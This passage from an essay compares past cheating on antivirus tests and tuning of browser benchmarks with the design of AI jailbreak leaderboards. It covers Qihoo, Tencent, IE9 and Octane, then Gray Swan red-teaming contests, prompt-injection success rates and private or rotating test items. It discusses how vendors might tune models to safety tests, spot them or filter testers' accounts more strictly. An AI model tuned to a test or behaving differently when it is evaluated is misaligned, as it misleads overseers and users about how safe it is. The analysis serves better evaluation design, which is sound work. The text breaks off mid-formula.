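Labs also counted false alarms separately, to stop vendors from raising their detection rates by flagging files indiscriminately. For its *False Alarm Test September 2015* (2015), AV-Comparatives scanned clean files it had collected independently. It counted several alarms on the same software as one and allowed ten before lowering a product's score. The results ranged from none for ESET and Panda to 139 for Baidu. AV-Comparatives counted alarms on obscure files in full, because a faulty rule that flags an obscure program may later flag a popular one.

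The false-alarm count serves the same purpose as an over-refusal test for an AI model. A strict standard requires a large set of harmless items. Tech Support Alert's *VB100* describes later VB100 rules under which a product could wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 clean files (0.01%). A set of a few hundred harmless requests is too small to confirm a rate that low.

### The "cheat mode" in Dr Solomon's scanner

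Some disputes were about products that behaved differently during a test. In April 1997, McAfee accused its rival Dr Solomon's of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. Jakub Kaminski, technical editor of Virus Bulletin, explained in a guest editorial for the magazine (1997) that the scanner switched on heuristics once it had found eleven different infections. Heuristics look for virus-like features instead of matching known viruses. Dr Solomon's had not documented the option that turned this behaviour off.

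McAfee argued that it knew of no customer with enough infections on one computer to turn on the heuristics in Dr Solomon's scanner automatically, so only a reviewer's virus collection would do so. Dr Solomon's replied that a badly infected computer needed a more thorough scan, and that any customer could turn the heuristics on by hand.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the ordinary scan catches 90% of viruses and the heuristics catch half of the rest. A reviewer who scans 1,000 infected files will switch on the heuristics after about a dozen and measure a detection rate of almost 95%. A customer with one infected file has a 90% chance of detecting it. If the reviewer then times the scanner on a clean disk, the heuristics stay off and don't slow it down, so the product's detection and speed scores come from different modes.

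Kaminski thought that the feature helped more in reviews than in real life, but that it was silly to condemn a method that caught more viruses. Both points are fair, because the switch took no protection away from anyone but made the score a poor guide to what most customers would get. An AI vendor could produce a similar gap with an honest safeguard. If a service tightened its filters after several suspicious requests from one account, a tester who sent hundreds of requests would face stronger defences than an attacker who sent one.

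No authority ruled on the alleged cheat mode. The following month, Virus Bulletin (1997) reported that the UK's advertising regulator had upheld a complaint by Dr Solomon's about an unrelated McAfee advertisement. In June 1998, McAfee's successor company agreed to buy Dr Solomon's for about $640 million, according to Virus Bulletin (1998).

### Copied detections

A vendor can also raise its score by copying its rivals' detections. If a tester builds a collection from files that several scanners already flag, a vendor loses points for not flagging those files, even the harmless ones. The easiest way to protect the score is then to add a detection without analysing the file. Marx and Dessmann wrote in 2007 that quite a few companies did this after enough competitors had flagged a file.

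Kaspersky tested whether other vendors copied its detections. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) describes how Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a public service that scans each file with many products. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the files that Kaspersky had falsely marked. In an earlier experiment by a German computer magazine, which Kalkuhl (2010) recounts, more than 20 scanners eventually flagged a single clean file.

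ESET, which was not among the 14 vendors, pointed out that several of them had flagged only one or two of the files. Some may have added the files automatically rather than as a policy of following Kaspersky. The experiment also can't show how much of the copying was meant to improve test scores, since a vendor might trust a competitor's verdict to save time. Kalkuhl, a Kaspersky analyst, nevertheless blamed the tests. His explanation is plausible because the tests penalised a missed detection whether or not the file was dangerous.

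Copying also gave vendors a way to hurt each other. According to the Lincoln Daily News version of a Reuters story, former Kaspersky employees told Reuters in August 2015 that the company had gone on to doctor common software files so that rivals would flag the clean originals. The claim is based on those employees' accounts. A company statement quoted in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* described the 2010 experiment as a single, public exercise with harmless files.

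### Qihoo 360's two configurations

The clearest case of a vendor submitting a different product came in 2015. The Chinese company Qihoo 360 offered free antivirus software with four detection engines, including its own, QVM, and one licensed from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender. Qihoo had long been a middling performer, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, but that year it tied for first place in an AV-TEST ranking with Kaspersky and Bitdefender itself.

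On 30 April, three labs reported in *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* that every product Qihoo had submitted had Bitdefender's engine on and QVM off. As far as the labs could tell, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Their test data indicated that customers were getting considerably weaker protection and more false alarms. Customers could change the settings, but most people never do, so the labs test products with default settings.

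When the labs asked Qihoo to explain, it first confirmed smaller adjustments, such as sending the product's online queries to servers near the labs. It did not confirm that the engines differed until the labs had asked several times. The labs revoked all of Qihoo's certificates and rankings for the year so far.

Qihoo denied manipulating the tests. In the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had clearly declared the configuration when it submitted the software. It said it used its own engine for the public because most of its users had low-powered devices, and the other engine "to satisfy lab conditions". It also said the labs judged products by the habits of Western users. It told Tom's Guide that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign labs. It then withdrew from all three labs' tests.

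Qihoo's defence is partly reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company submitted a configuration that its customers didn't get by default. A lab in Austria may well classify as malware an add-on that millions of people in China use on purpose, and a lighter engine may suit an old computer. But if the lighter engine was the better choice for Qihoo's customers, they needed to see that engine's score.

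Labs could guard against special test versions by downloading products themselves, as a customer would. That might not have been enough with Qihoo, because the labs found the test configuration even in versions on supposedly public parts of its websites. They would have had to compare those versions with copies from ordinary users in China.

### What the labs found at Tencent and Baidu

Qihoo responded to the investigation by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The labs found markers in both companies' software containing the names of testing labs, which suggested that the products might behave differently during a test. They found similar markers in Qihoo's products. But they saw no evidence that the markers gave a significant advantage, and Baidu and Tencent offered what the labs considered good reasons for including them.

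Within a week, however, the labs found a separate problem at Tencent, in tests of how much a product slows a computer down. Andreas Marx of AV-TEST told iTnews (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*) that a sudden month-to-month improvement had made the lab suspicious. The lab discovered that Tencent's scanner recognised the speed test's programs by file name and skipped them. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's performance fell significantly. Rewording a known jailbreak works on the same principle as this check.

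Tencent had updated the list of skipped programs with the tools for each new benchmark. Hawes explained in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that the software sent so much data back to Tencent that the labs could hardly keep anything secret. Testers of closed AI models have much the same difficulty keeping their tests secret.

Unlike Qihoo, Tencent gave the labs the same product it gave the public. All recent public versions contained the exceptions, so malware with the right file name could have escaped the scanner on customers' computers too. The labs revoked the affected awards for 2015, but Tencent stayed in the tests, and AV-Comparatives included it in the false-alarm test that September. The labs were still examining Baidu in early May, and there is no published finding that it had cheated.

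A commenter on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier, blamed the labs, arguing that testers should expect deviousness and give the test files random names, which would take seconds. This is good advice, but it doesn't excuse Tencent, which created a security hole to look faster.

### AMTSO and the NSS Labs lawsuit

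Arguments over bad tests had already led the industry to organise. In 2008, it set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to improve testing, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. AMTSO, whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted its first testing standard in May 2018. TechTarget reports that, to comply, a lab must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before a test begins, so that vendors can comment on the design.

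NSS Labs, an American testing company and AMTSO member, sued AMTSO and three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) in September 2018. Its main claim was that the vendors would let a lab test their products only if it followed AMTSO's standard, according to MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec claiming security testing conspiracy*. Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* reports that the complaint also accused the vendors of threatening to withhold business from testers that voted against the standard.

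According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike had already asked a court in 2017 to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report that rated CrowdStrike's product poorly, and the judge refused. CrowdStrike's complaint about the quality of the test had some substance. In a later settlement, NSS Labs withdrew the results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised.

A federal judge dismissed NSS Labs' antitrust claims in August 2019. According to TechTarget, the judge ruled that NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December. The case ended without settling whether any vendor used the standard to punish unwelcome testers. Schwabe's *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO* notes that vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, so they had enough members to influence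 the standard.

Advance notice of a test plan lets vendors point out a faulty setup before an unfair result is published, which might have spared NSS Labs its retraction. It also lets vendors prepare for the test, so notice is safest when the plan describes the method without identifying the test items.

### How far the comparison holds

Antivirus software and AI safeguards both face attackers who adapt, so a good score can go out of date even if the product does not change. In both industries, vendors can tune a product to the test and benefit from the public result. The Tencent case also shows that improving a score can take far less work than improving the product, since adding file names to a list must be much easier than making a scanner faster. The argument about jailbreak tables depends most on this premise, and the Tencent case is direct evidence for it, although it comes from a speed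 test in another industry.

The antivirus labs had some advantages over today's jailbreak testers. Most of their files were plainly malicious, and although some borderline software was disputed, a lab could usually run a file and see what it did. A jailbreak tester has to judge whether a written answer would help someone do harm. The labs could also keep a copy of a product and examine it for as long as they liked, as AV-TEST did with Tencent's. A closed AI model stays on its vendor's servers, where the vendor can change it between tests.

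Antivirus vendors took part in the tests voluntarily, and often paid to. Labs could punish them by withdrawing certificates the vendors were already advertising, but Qihoo escaped further scrutiny by leaving. Payment also gave certifiers a reason to be lenient. Marx and Dessmann noted that the WildList's owner sold certification based on the list, so it could earn more if the test was easy to pass. Publishers of jailbreak tables have no certificate to withdraw, but they mostly rank models whether or not the vendors agree, so a vendor can't simply leave the ranking.

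Jailbreak tests are probably easier to game than the large antivirus tests were, because they have fewer items and less certain verdicts. Gaming may also be harder to prove. Tencent left a readable list of file names in its product, but retraining a model on the test prompts leaves no such obvious evidence.

### Whether customers were worse off

The harm to customers varied. Tencent's exceptions made its product less secure in order to raise its score, although the labs reported no attacks that used them. Qihoo's customers would probably have had the same default engine without the tests, but the rankings misled them about its quality, and the company claimed 509 million monthly users of its PC products. In iTnews' *Chinese security vendor caught cheating in AV test*, Andreas Clementi of AV-Comparatives warned that misusing tests for marketing would lead to more successful attacks in the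 long run, but he gave no figures.

Some evidence suggests that the tests also helped. By 1999, most products detected nearly everything on the WildList, which covered the viruses people were most likely to encounter. In 2007, old email worms were still circulating in large numbers, and Marx and Dessmann thought that even outdated antivirus software would stop them. They wanted those worms to stay on the list so that no vendor could stop detecting them. Some of the old signatures that Genes resented were therefore still protecting people, though signatures for Windows 95 viruses are harder to justify.

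The tests may not have caused the improvement, because vendors also had customers who complained about infections. But they probably raised the minimum standard for common, known malware, since a vendor could not pass without detecting it. They did less to encourage protection against new threats until labs began to use fresher samples and live attacks.

The two vendors that the labs punished in 2015 had both finished among AV-TEST's top six in results published that March, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015). This fits the idea that leading vendors gain most from tuning their products to the details of a test. But two cases are weak evidence, and labs may look harder at products that suddenly do well.

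## How browser makers tuned for benchmarks

Browser makers have competed on public speed tests since the late 2000s and have faced much the same temptations as antivirus vendors. Some of their engineers later described in detail how they had raised their scores and how doing so had hurt users.

JavaScript is the programming language that makes web pages interactive, and every browser has a JavaScript engine that runs it. A JavaScript benchmark times engines on the same fixed set of programs so that the results are comparable, and anyone can read the programs' code. An engineer can therefore find the operation that takes longest and make it faster, which may speed up ordinary web pages or only the benchmark.

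SunSpider, the first influential benchmark of this kind, began in 2007 as a tool for the engineers of WebKit, the project behind Apple's Safari browser. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 0.9* offered it to other engine developers and deliberately left out comparisons between browsers. Other people soon made those comparisons. In *Sunspider 0.9.1 preview*, Stachowiak (2009), of Apple, wrote that the team hesitated to change the tests much because people had long used them to compare browsers and versions. Keeping the tests stable let people compare new scores with old ones, but it also gave vendors years to study the same programs.

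### Internet Explorer 9 and the missing loop

On 17 November 2010, Microsoft released a preview of Internet Explorer 9 that finished the SunSpider benchmark in 234.6 milliseconds, according to Taft (2010), in *Microsoft Releases IE9 Platform Preview 7*. Microsoft's *IE9 Platform Preview 7…blazing fast!* (2010) cited SunSpider in calling the browser's engine "the fastest JavaScript engine on earth". Yet Dean Hachamovitch, who ran the Internet Explorer team, described such tests as "at best not very useful, and at worst misleading" in Microsoft's *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance*. The company evidently thought first place was worth advertising even though it had little respect for the ranking.

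Rob Sayre, an engineer at the rival browser maker Mozilla, noticed an odd result in one of SunSpider's tests, math-cordic. Internet Explorer finished it in about 1 millisecond, while other browsers took about 10, according to Softpedia (2010). The test approximates sines and cosines, and its central function looks roughly like this:

```
function cordic():
    set starting values for x and y
    repeat 12 times:
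        calculate a better x and y
    (end, without returning x or y)
```

Nothing outside the function uses x or y, so an engine can delete the loop without changing how the rest of the program behaves. Compiler engineers call this dead-code elimination, a standard way to make programs smaller and faster.

Sayre made two variants of the test, one with an extra `true;` statement and the other with an extra `return;`. Neither addition should have affected the running time much. SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors* reports that Internet Explorer ran the edited versions about 20 times more slowly than the original.

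Some websites accused Microsoft of cheating, although Sayre's post had only raised over-specialisation as a possible problem. Microsoft replied that the engine had no special case for any benchmark. It said developers often write dead code without knowing it, and that math-cordic happened to be written in exactly the way that triggers the optimisation. The engine removed only some kinds of dead code because a longer analysis could make pages less responsive. OSNews' *Internet Explorer 9 Is Not Cheating on SunSpider Benchmark* accepted this explanation and praised the feature as smart engineering that other browsers lacked.

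Sayre wasn't persuaded. In a reply that LiveSide quotes, he pointed out that the engine did not eliminate multiplication or division, which are slower than the operations it did eliminate. The operations it covered were the ones in math-cordic. He concluded that Microsoft had apparently tested the feature only on SunSpider.

Sayre worked for a competitor, but his evidence was good. Microsoft explained why an engine would delete the original loop, but not why adding `true;` would stop it. The feature was probably a real optimisation that engineers had developed using SunSpider and had not yet generalised. That counts as patching to the test, whatever the engineers' motives.

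The gain was small, but it may have affected the ranking. Microsoft conceded that a rewritten test would bring its math-cordic result into line with other browsers. If that result had been 10 milliseconds instead of 1, its SunSpider total would have risen by about 4%, from 234.6 milliseconds to about 244. This estimate is rough because Sayre and Microsoft probably used different computers. Microsoft said the browsers' totals were converging to within thousandths of a second, so nine milliseconds could change a browser's rank by one place or more.

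In July 2011, the benchmark's maintainers tried to stop engines from eliminating the test as dead code (Stachowiak, 2011, *Changeset 90317 in webkit*). Until then, an engine could still have earned credit on the unmodified benchmark for skipping the work.

### Editing the test

Sayre's method works for any product that a tester can run. The tester makes a change that should not affect the result, and then compares the two scores:

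sensitivity = time on the edited test ÷ time on the original test

If an optimisation is general, the ratio should be close to 1. A much higher ratio means the speed-up depends on details of the original. Rewording a jailbreak prompt tests a model's safeguards in the same way.

An engineer on V8, the engine in Google's Chrome, ran a similar check on V8 itself. *The truth about traditional JavaScript benchmarks* describes a test in Mozilla's Kraken benchmark that generates sound waves. The program spends much of its time calculating remainders after division by 2,048. Division is slow, but when the divisor is a power of two, an engine can get the remainder with a much faster operation. V8's older compiler detected, as the program ran, that the divisor was always 2,048 and used the faster operation.

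The engineer then added a second sound generator with a different divisor. The program ran it once and never used its output, but the compiler still abandoned the shortcut everywhere. V8's newer compiler instead checks each time whether the divisor is a power of two.

| Engine and test | Original | Edited | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 9 preview, math-cordic | 1 ms | About 20 ms | About 20 |
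| V8 with its older compiler, Kraken sound test | 64 ms | 81 ms | 1.27 |
| V8 with its newer compiler, Kraken sound test | 69 ms | 69 ms | 1.00 |

The last row also serves as a control. If the added generator had itself taken 17 milliseconds, it would have slowed down the newer compiler too.

On the original test, the older compiler is 5 milliseconds faster. A vendor that replaced the narrow shortcut with the general one would therefore do worse in a ranking based on that test. *The truth about traditional JavaScript benchmarks* (2016) draws a similar lesson for engineers who use benchmarks to catch mistakes, since Kraken would not reveal an accidental return to the narrow version.

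The same account describes a trick that responded to the benchmark as a whole. An engine must occasionally pause for garbage collection, which clears memory that a program no longer needs. V8 finished SunSpider in only about 200 milliseconds, so a single 30-millisecond pause could spoil its score. SunSpider ran each short test in a new frame, a page within the page. V8 detected frames appearing and disappearing rapidly and cleared its memory between them, while the timer was stopped. Any ordinary application that created frames in the same pattern could suffer needless pauses. The engineer advised developers, "Don't let your application look like SunSpider!" The trick resembles Tencent's antivirus scanner recognising a speed test's programs by name, although V8 still did the work and changed only the timing.

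Phone makers had an even stronger incentive to score well, because reviewers used SunSpider to compare phones. According to the V8 engineer, some of them shipped old versions of V8 that scored better on SunSpider but had security holes that Google had long since fixed. The engineer doesn't name the companies or say how many phones were affected. If the account is right, these vendors knowingly gave customers a less secure product to raise a public speed score.

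Vendors sometimes gave up some benchmark performance to make real pages faster. V8 used to store recently calculated sines and cosines, which helped on a SunSpider test that repeatedly used the same three angles. On real pages, where the angles vary, checking the stored values mostly wasted time. The V8 team removed this feature in 2013 and 2014 and accepted a serious loss on SunSpider.

### Why Google retired Octane

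Google released its own benchmark, Octane, in August 2012, partly to fix the weaknesses of tests like SunSpider. Chromium Blog's *Octane* (2012) criticised existing benchmarks as artificial. The new benchmark added five tests made from well-known web applications and libraries to Google's earlier suite. The full set had 17 tests, including a physics engine and a Microsoft compiler.

Less than five years later, on 12 April 2017, the V8 team stopped recommending Octane. V8's *Retiring Octane* credits the benchmark with real improvements in its first few years. It had led engine developers to make heavy calculations fast enough for JavaScript to compete with languages such as C++ and Java, and to avoid long garbage-collection pauses. By 2015, however, most engines had the optimisations that Octane rewarded, and further score gains brought less and less benefit on real pages.

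In V8's measurements, the engine spent more than 70% of its time on Octane executing JavaScript and collecting garbage. On ordinary websites, it spent less than 30% on execution and never more than 5% on garbage collection, with much of the rest spent reading and compiling code. Doubling the speed of both execution and garbage collection would have cut Octane's running time by more than 35%, but the engine's time on an ordinary page by less than 18%. At most about half of the improvement would have carried over, even if the change had no side effects.

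Some changes did have side effects. One of Octane's tests builds huge data structures and measures how often garbage collection interrupts the program. V8 normally puts new objects in a small area of memory that it clears often, and copies the ones still in use to a long-term area. In this test, nearly all the objects survived, so the copying was wasted. The V8 team changed the engine to detect which parts of a program create long-lived objects and to put objects from those parts straight into the long-term area. The score on that test rose by more than 250%.

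The team expected real applications to benefit too. But many web frameworks create all their objects in one shared piece of code, which first makes the long-lived parts of a page and later makes temporary objects. V8 chose where to store objects based on the first batch, so it put the temporary ones in long-term storage too. That storage then filled up and needed time-consuming cleaning. Applications built with Ember, a popular framework, became slower, and their developers complained loudly.

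Other tuning caused similar harm. Compilers often copy a small function's code into the place that calls it, which saves the time a call takes but makes the program larger. Doing this aggressively improved Octane scores but increased compilation time and memory use in real applications. An optimisation of one JavaScript operator, `instanceof`, suited a few of Octane's tests but significantly slowed programs on Node.js, which uses V8 to run JavaScript on servers.

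One improvement came from a bug in the benchmark. Octane's physics test checks which of two objects is smaller, but the objects have no meaningful order. JavaScript converts both to the same text, so "less than" is always false and "greater than or equal" is always true. The V8 engineer found a way for the compiler to skip the comparison. Editing the test by hand to get the same effect raised its score from 48,063 to 55,359, or about 15%. The engineer first thought ordinary programs would often contain the same mistake, but later concluded that the change was useful only for the benchmark.

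This was an honest mistake, and Octane's history includes several like it. A team can keep improving a score, believing that users will benefit, and discover years later that the benefits have stopped. *On JavaScript Performance Wars* (Ramel, 2016) quotes an outsider's warning from about 2010 that engine developers were tuning to unrepresentative benchmarks because they had no credible ones. The speaker feared that programmers would then change how they wrote code to suit the badly tuned engines.

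The V8 team turned to recordings of about 25 real websites. Over a year, its optimisations made pages load 10% to 20% faster on average, according to V8. The same changes raised its score on another benchmark, Speedometer, by 20% to 30%. Google chose the websites itself, so these figures aren't an independent check, but they show that a team can improve the product first and then check whether its benchmark score rises too.

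### Giving rivals a vote

WebKit's developers created Speedometer in 2014. It simulates a person using a web application, for instance by adding and deleting to-do items, and includes versions of the application built with different frameworks. V8's developers found that Speedometer's demands on the engine were much closer to those of real websites than Octane's were.

Control of Speedometer gradually spread to WebKit's rivals. Apple and Google worked together on version 2, and Osmani (2017), in *Speedometer 2.0*, asked other browser makers to approve it, though their approval was not required for release. Version 3, released in March 2024, was the first to give the developers of all three major browser engines (WebKit, Google's Blink and Mozilla's Gecko) a formal say. Engadget's *Google, Apple and Mozilla team up to build a better browser benchmark* said that having competitors write the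 test that ranks them sounded like a recipe for disaster, but that the rules should prevent unfair advantages.

Speedometer's governance policy sorts changes by how much they could affect the benchmark:

- A trivial change, which cannot affect the official score, needs one reviewer from a participating project who did not write it.
- A change to an official test needs the support of at least two of the three projects, with no strong objection from the third within ten business days.
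- A new version, or a change to the rules themselves, needs the approval of all three.

A vendor therefore can't add a test that suits its own engine unless at least one rival agrees. According to Kober's *Speedometer 3* (2024), the developers also picked frameworks partly from a survey of what websites use, and measured which browser functions dominated the score. One function for inserting content into a page took up about 14% of the time in version 2.1 but 4.5% in version 3, which reduced the reward for tuning it. Version 3 also timed some of the work of drawing the page, which earlier versions had missed.

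JetStream, a benchmark for heavier calculations, adopted the same rules for its third version in March 2026. *Announcing JetStream 3.0* (2026) reports that the developers removed some small tests that were no longer useful and gave less weight to the SunSpider tests, which were still in the suite almost two decades after their first release.

The previous version of JetStream had also shown how a scoring formula can encourage pointless work. For WebAssembly, a format for running programs written in other languages, one part of the score was

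score = 5,000 ÷ startup time in milliseconds

Cutting 0.1 milliseconds from a startup time of 100 raises this score by 0.1%. Cutting the same amount from a startup time of 2 raises it by about 5%. The faster engines became, the more they gained from savings that no user could notice. WebKit's *Introducing the JetStream 3 Benchmark Suite* recounts what happened next. The benchmark's clock rounded down to whole milliseconds, so WebKit's engine eventually recorded a time of zero on some of the smaller tests and earned an infinite score. The developers had to cap the result at 5,000. (FAR.AI's cost per jailbreak has the same weakness when the testers find none.)

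Joint control has probably reduced bias towards any one vendor, but it can't stop all three from tuning to tests they wrote together. They also know the tests long before release. *Announcing Speedometer 3.0* (2024) mentions that every major engine had already been optimised for the new version during the previous year. Joint control could even slow down repairs, since any one of the three projects can block a new version.

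Vendors still advertise their scores. In 2026, Google's *A Double Victory for Web Speed* announced record Chrome scores of 61 on Speedometer 3.1 and 469 on JetStream 3. Google said the gains translate directly into a faster experience for users, but it gave no figures for real websites, whereas the V8 team had given such figures after its year of working on those sites.

The new tests seem to be directing effort to useful places. JetStream 3 includes calculations with very large whole numbers, for example, and both Google and WebKit found and fixed weaknesses in how their engines handled these. But Octane also brought useful improvements in its first years, so early gains can't show that the new rules prevent the later decline. The makers' remedy is to replace tests more often. WebKit's engineers expect any benchmark to go out of date, and observe that after the easy improvements, later ones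 become more and more specific to the test.

### Why the same decline would be worse for safeguards

Tuning was easier to expose in browsers than it would be in a closed AI model. Microsoft did not publish Internet Explorer's source code, but Sayre had the test's code and, like the antivirus labs, his own copy of the product. He also knew that adding `true;` to a program does not change what it calculates, so a twentyfold slowdown needed an explanation. A reworded jailbreak is never exactly equivalent to the original and may fail only because the new wording is less persuasive. A tester would need many rewordings, and results from other models for comparison, to be similarly confident of tuning.

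Nobody designs websites to find the operations a browser handles badly, so an engine that speeds up nine common operations out of ten will make most pages faster. But a model that resists nine kinds of attack out of ten may still fail against anyone who tries the tenth, and attackers have good reason to look for it. A score raised by narrow tuning therefore overstates the real improvement more in a jailbreak test than in a speed test.

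Octane also suggests that the two theories about jailbreak tables could both be right at different times. FAR.AI expects public comparison to push vendors into adopting known defences, and Octane similarly pushed browser makers into adopting known compiler techniques until about 2015. Once most engines had those techniques, the score began to reward changes that slowed real pages down. If jailbreak tables follow the same course, the first editions will do the most good, and a table will need new attacks by the time most of its vendors have adopted the standard defences.

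## Table designs that change what vendors gain

A publisher can weaken the argument against jailbreak tables by changing how it builds its own. For its December 2026 table, Gray Swan hides its test items and collects attacks from contests with cash prizes. Artificial Analysis's table from the same month relies mostly on public tests, but marks a model down for refusing harmless requests.

| Design | Premise it weakens | Main cost | Example |
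|---|---|---|---|
| Private or rotating items | Vendors can learn what the test contains | Outsiders cannot check the items | Gray Swan |
| Testing the product customers get | Raising the score is cheaper than raising resistance | The score can change whenever the vendor adjusts a filter | Artificial Analysis, for closed models |
| Hiding models' names from attackers | The order is partly mismeasurement | Little, but vendors may still recognise the test | Gray Swan's contests |
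| Adaptive human attackers | Raising the score is cheaper than raising resistance | Prize money, and results nobody can repeat exactly | Gray Swan's contests |
| Scoring harmless requests too | Raising the score is cheaper than raising resistance | The publisher has to choose a weight | Artificial Analysis |
| Tiers or intervals | Vendors gain from a slightly better place | Sharp incentives at each boundary | FAR.AI |
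| Time to fix before publication | None by itself | Vendors can fix the score as well as the hole | FAR.AI |
| Withdrawing results for cheating | Vendors gain from a better place | The tester needs proof | Antivirus labs |

### Private and rotating items

Gray Swan's researchers write the tracker's benchmarks and keep the items private so they stay out of training data. In its published advice for outside evaluators, OpenAI also favors private or newly written tasks. It suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, which would show that the model had already seen it.

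Private items still pass through the vendor's servers when the model is closed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a commitment by AI companies not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs without permission. It also reports that Anthropic gives external evaluators access with settings that prevent storage. These protections depend on the vendor keeping its word, and a tester who uses an ordinary customer account may not have the no-storage setting. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly bad at preserving evaluators' privacy.

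Keeping test items private also prevents outsiders from finding the tester's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to a list of supposedly harmful requests to discover that it included questions about dating apps. Outsiders can't read Gray Swan's chemical and biological items, so they have to trust its judgement about which requests are dangerous and which answers count as help.

One compromise is to publish some of the prompts and keep the rest private, as Scale AI does with its FORTRESS leaderboard. Outsiders can inspect the public prompts, and the gap between a model's scores on the two sets can help reveal tuning to the public ones.

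A table can also replace its items regularly. Suppose a narrow fix cuts the attack success rate on last year's items from 40% to 10% but does nothing against new ones. If the next edition keeps only a quarter of the old items, the vendor's attack success rate falls by 7.5 points instead of 30. The publisher then has to retest older models on the new items so that readers can compare editions, which is expensive for a table of 54 models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, retested older models when it expanded its task set, according to OpenAI.

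### Testing the product customers get

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their vendors' own services, so a vendor can't simply give it a special version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. But the vendor could still filter the tester's account more strictly. To check for this, the tester could repeat part of the test from accounts the vendor doesn't know about.

In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said every model in its public contests has guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes with unguarded models. The guardrails in a contest may still differ from those on the commercial product. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports list the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, and the attempt budget. Conley and Chang go further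 and want vendors to document how such settings affect safety.

### Crowds of human attackers

Gray Swan held its latest contest from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Of the 24 models Gray Swan ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

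The participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't concentrate on a famous model or go easy on a sponsor's. Hiding the models' names is less useful against vendors, who may recognise a sudden increase in jailbreaks on their own servers.

The sample is very large for a jailbreak test. If participants spread their messages evenly, each model received about 219,000. Messages from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, but even with a correlation of 0.1, the 219,000 would be equivalent to about 38,000 independent attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because a few prolific people may have sent much of the traffic. Only 1,179 participants achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each.

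A bigger problem is that Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt. An attack that always works but needs ten messages has a break rate of 10%, while one that works half the time with a single message has a rate of 50%. The rate is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort, but it understates the chance that a patient attacker will eventually succeed.

Vendors will find it much harder to tune a model against people who adapt than against a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in GPT-5.5 and used OpenAI's own coding tool to build software that applied it across many requests. FAR.AI later tested 1,500 static combinations on the same model and found no universal jailbreak, though OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerability in between. In an earlier Gray Swan contest on hijacking AI agents, participants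 made more than 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models, according to NIST.

Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks create a false sense of security. Zou is from Gray Swan, which sells the alternative to these benchmarks, but the GPT-5.5 result is consistent with the argument.

Good attackers are expensive. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants in the first contest could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become more robust, and attacks on AI agents take more technical skill to set up, so fewer people are able and willing to do the work.

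Results from different contests are hard to compare. In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The success rate had fallen to 2.8% by November 2026, which could reflect stronger models, different tasks or a less skilled crowd. Including one unchanged model in every contest would help separate these explanations.

### From a contest to a benchmark

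Gray Swan also uses attacks from the contests in benchmarks that it runs on new models. These saved attacks no longer adapt to the model being tested, so a vendor could prepare for them if they leaked or if the vendor had kept the traffic from an earlier contest.

Replaying a contest's attacks may also favour newer models, because people refined some of those attacks against the models in the contest but none against later ones. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another. Gray Swan could reduce the bias by excluding from each model's score the attacks that participants first found on that model.

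The misuse rankings show the chance of a break in one attempt, which can be much lower than the chance over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Ranking models at several attempt limits would make it harder for a vendor to gain by improving only the first response.

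### Counting harmless requests

Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into its Safety Index. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is Artificial Analysis's own test of whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

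The score is what Artificial Analysis calls a "refusal-weighted mean" of two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses (R) and the share of harmless requests it answers (C). Refusals count for more because the harms are severe. If the mean is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

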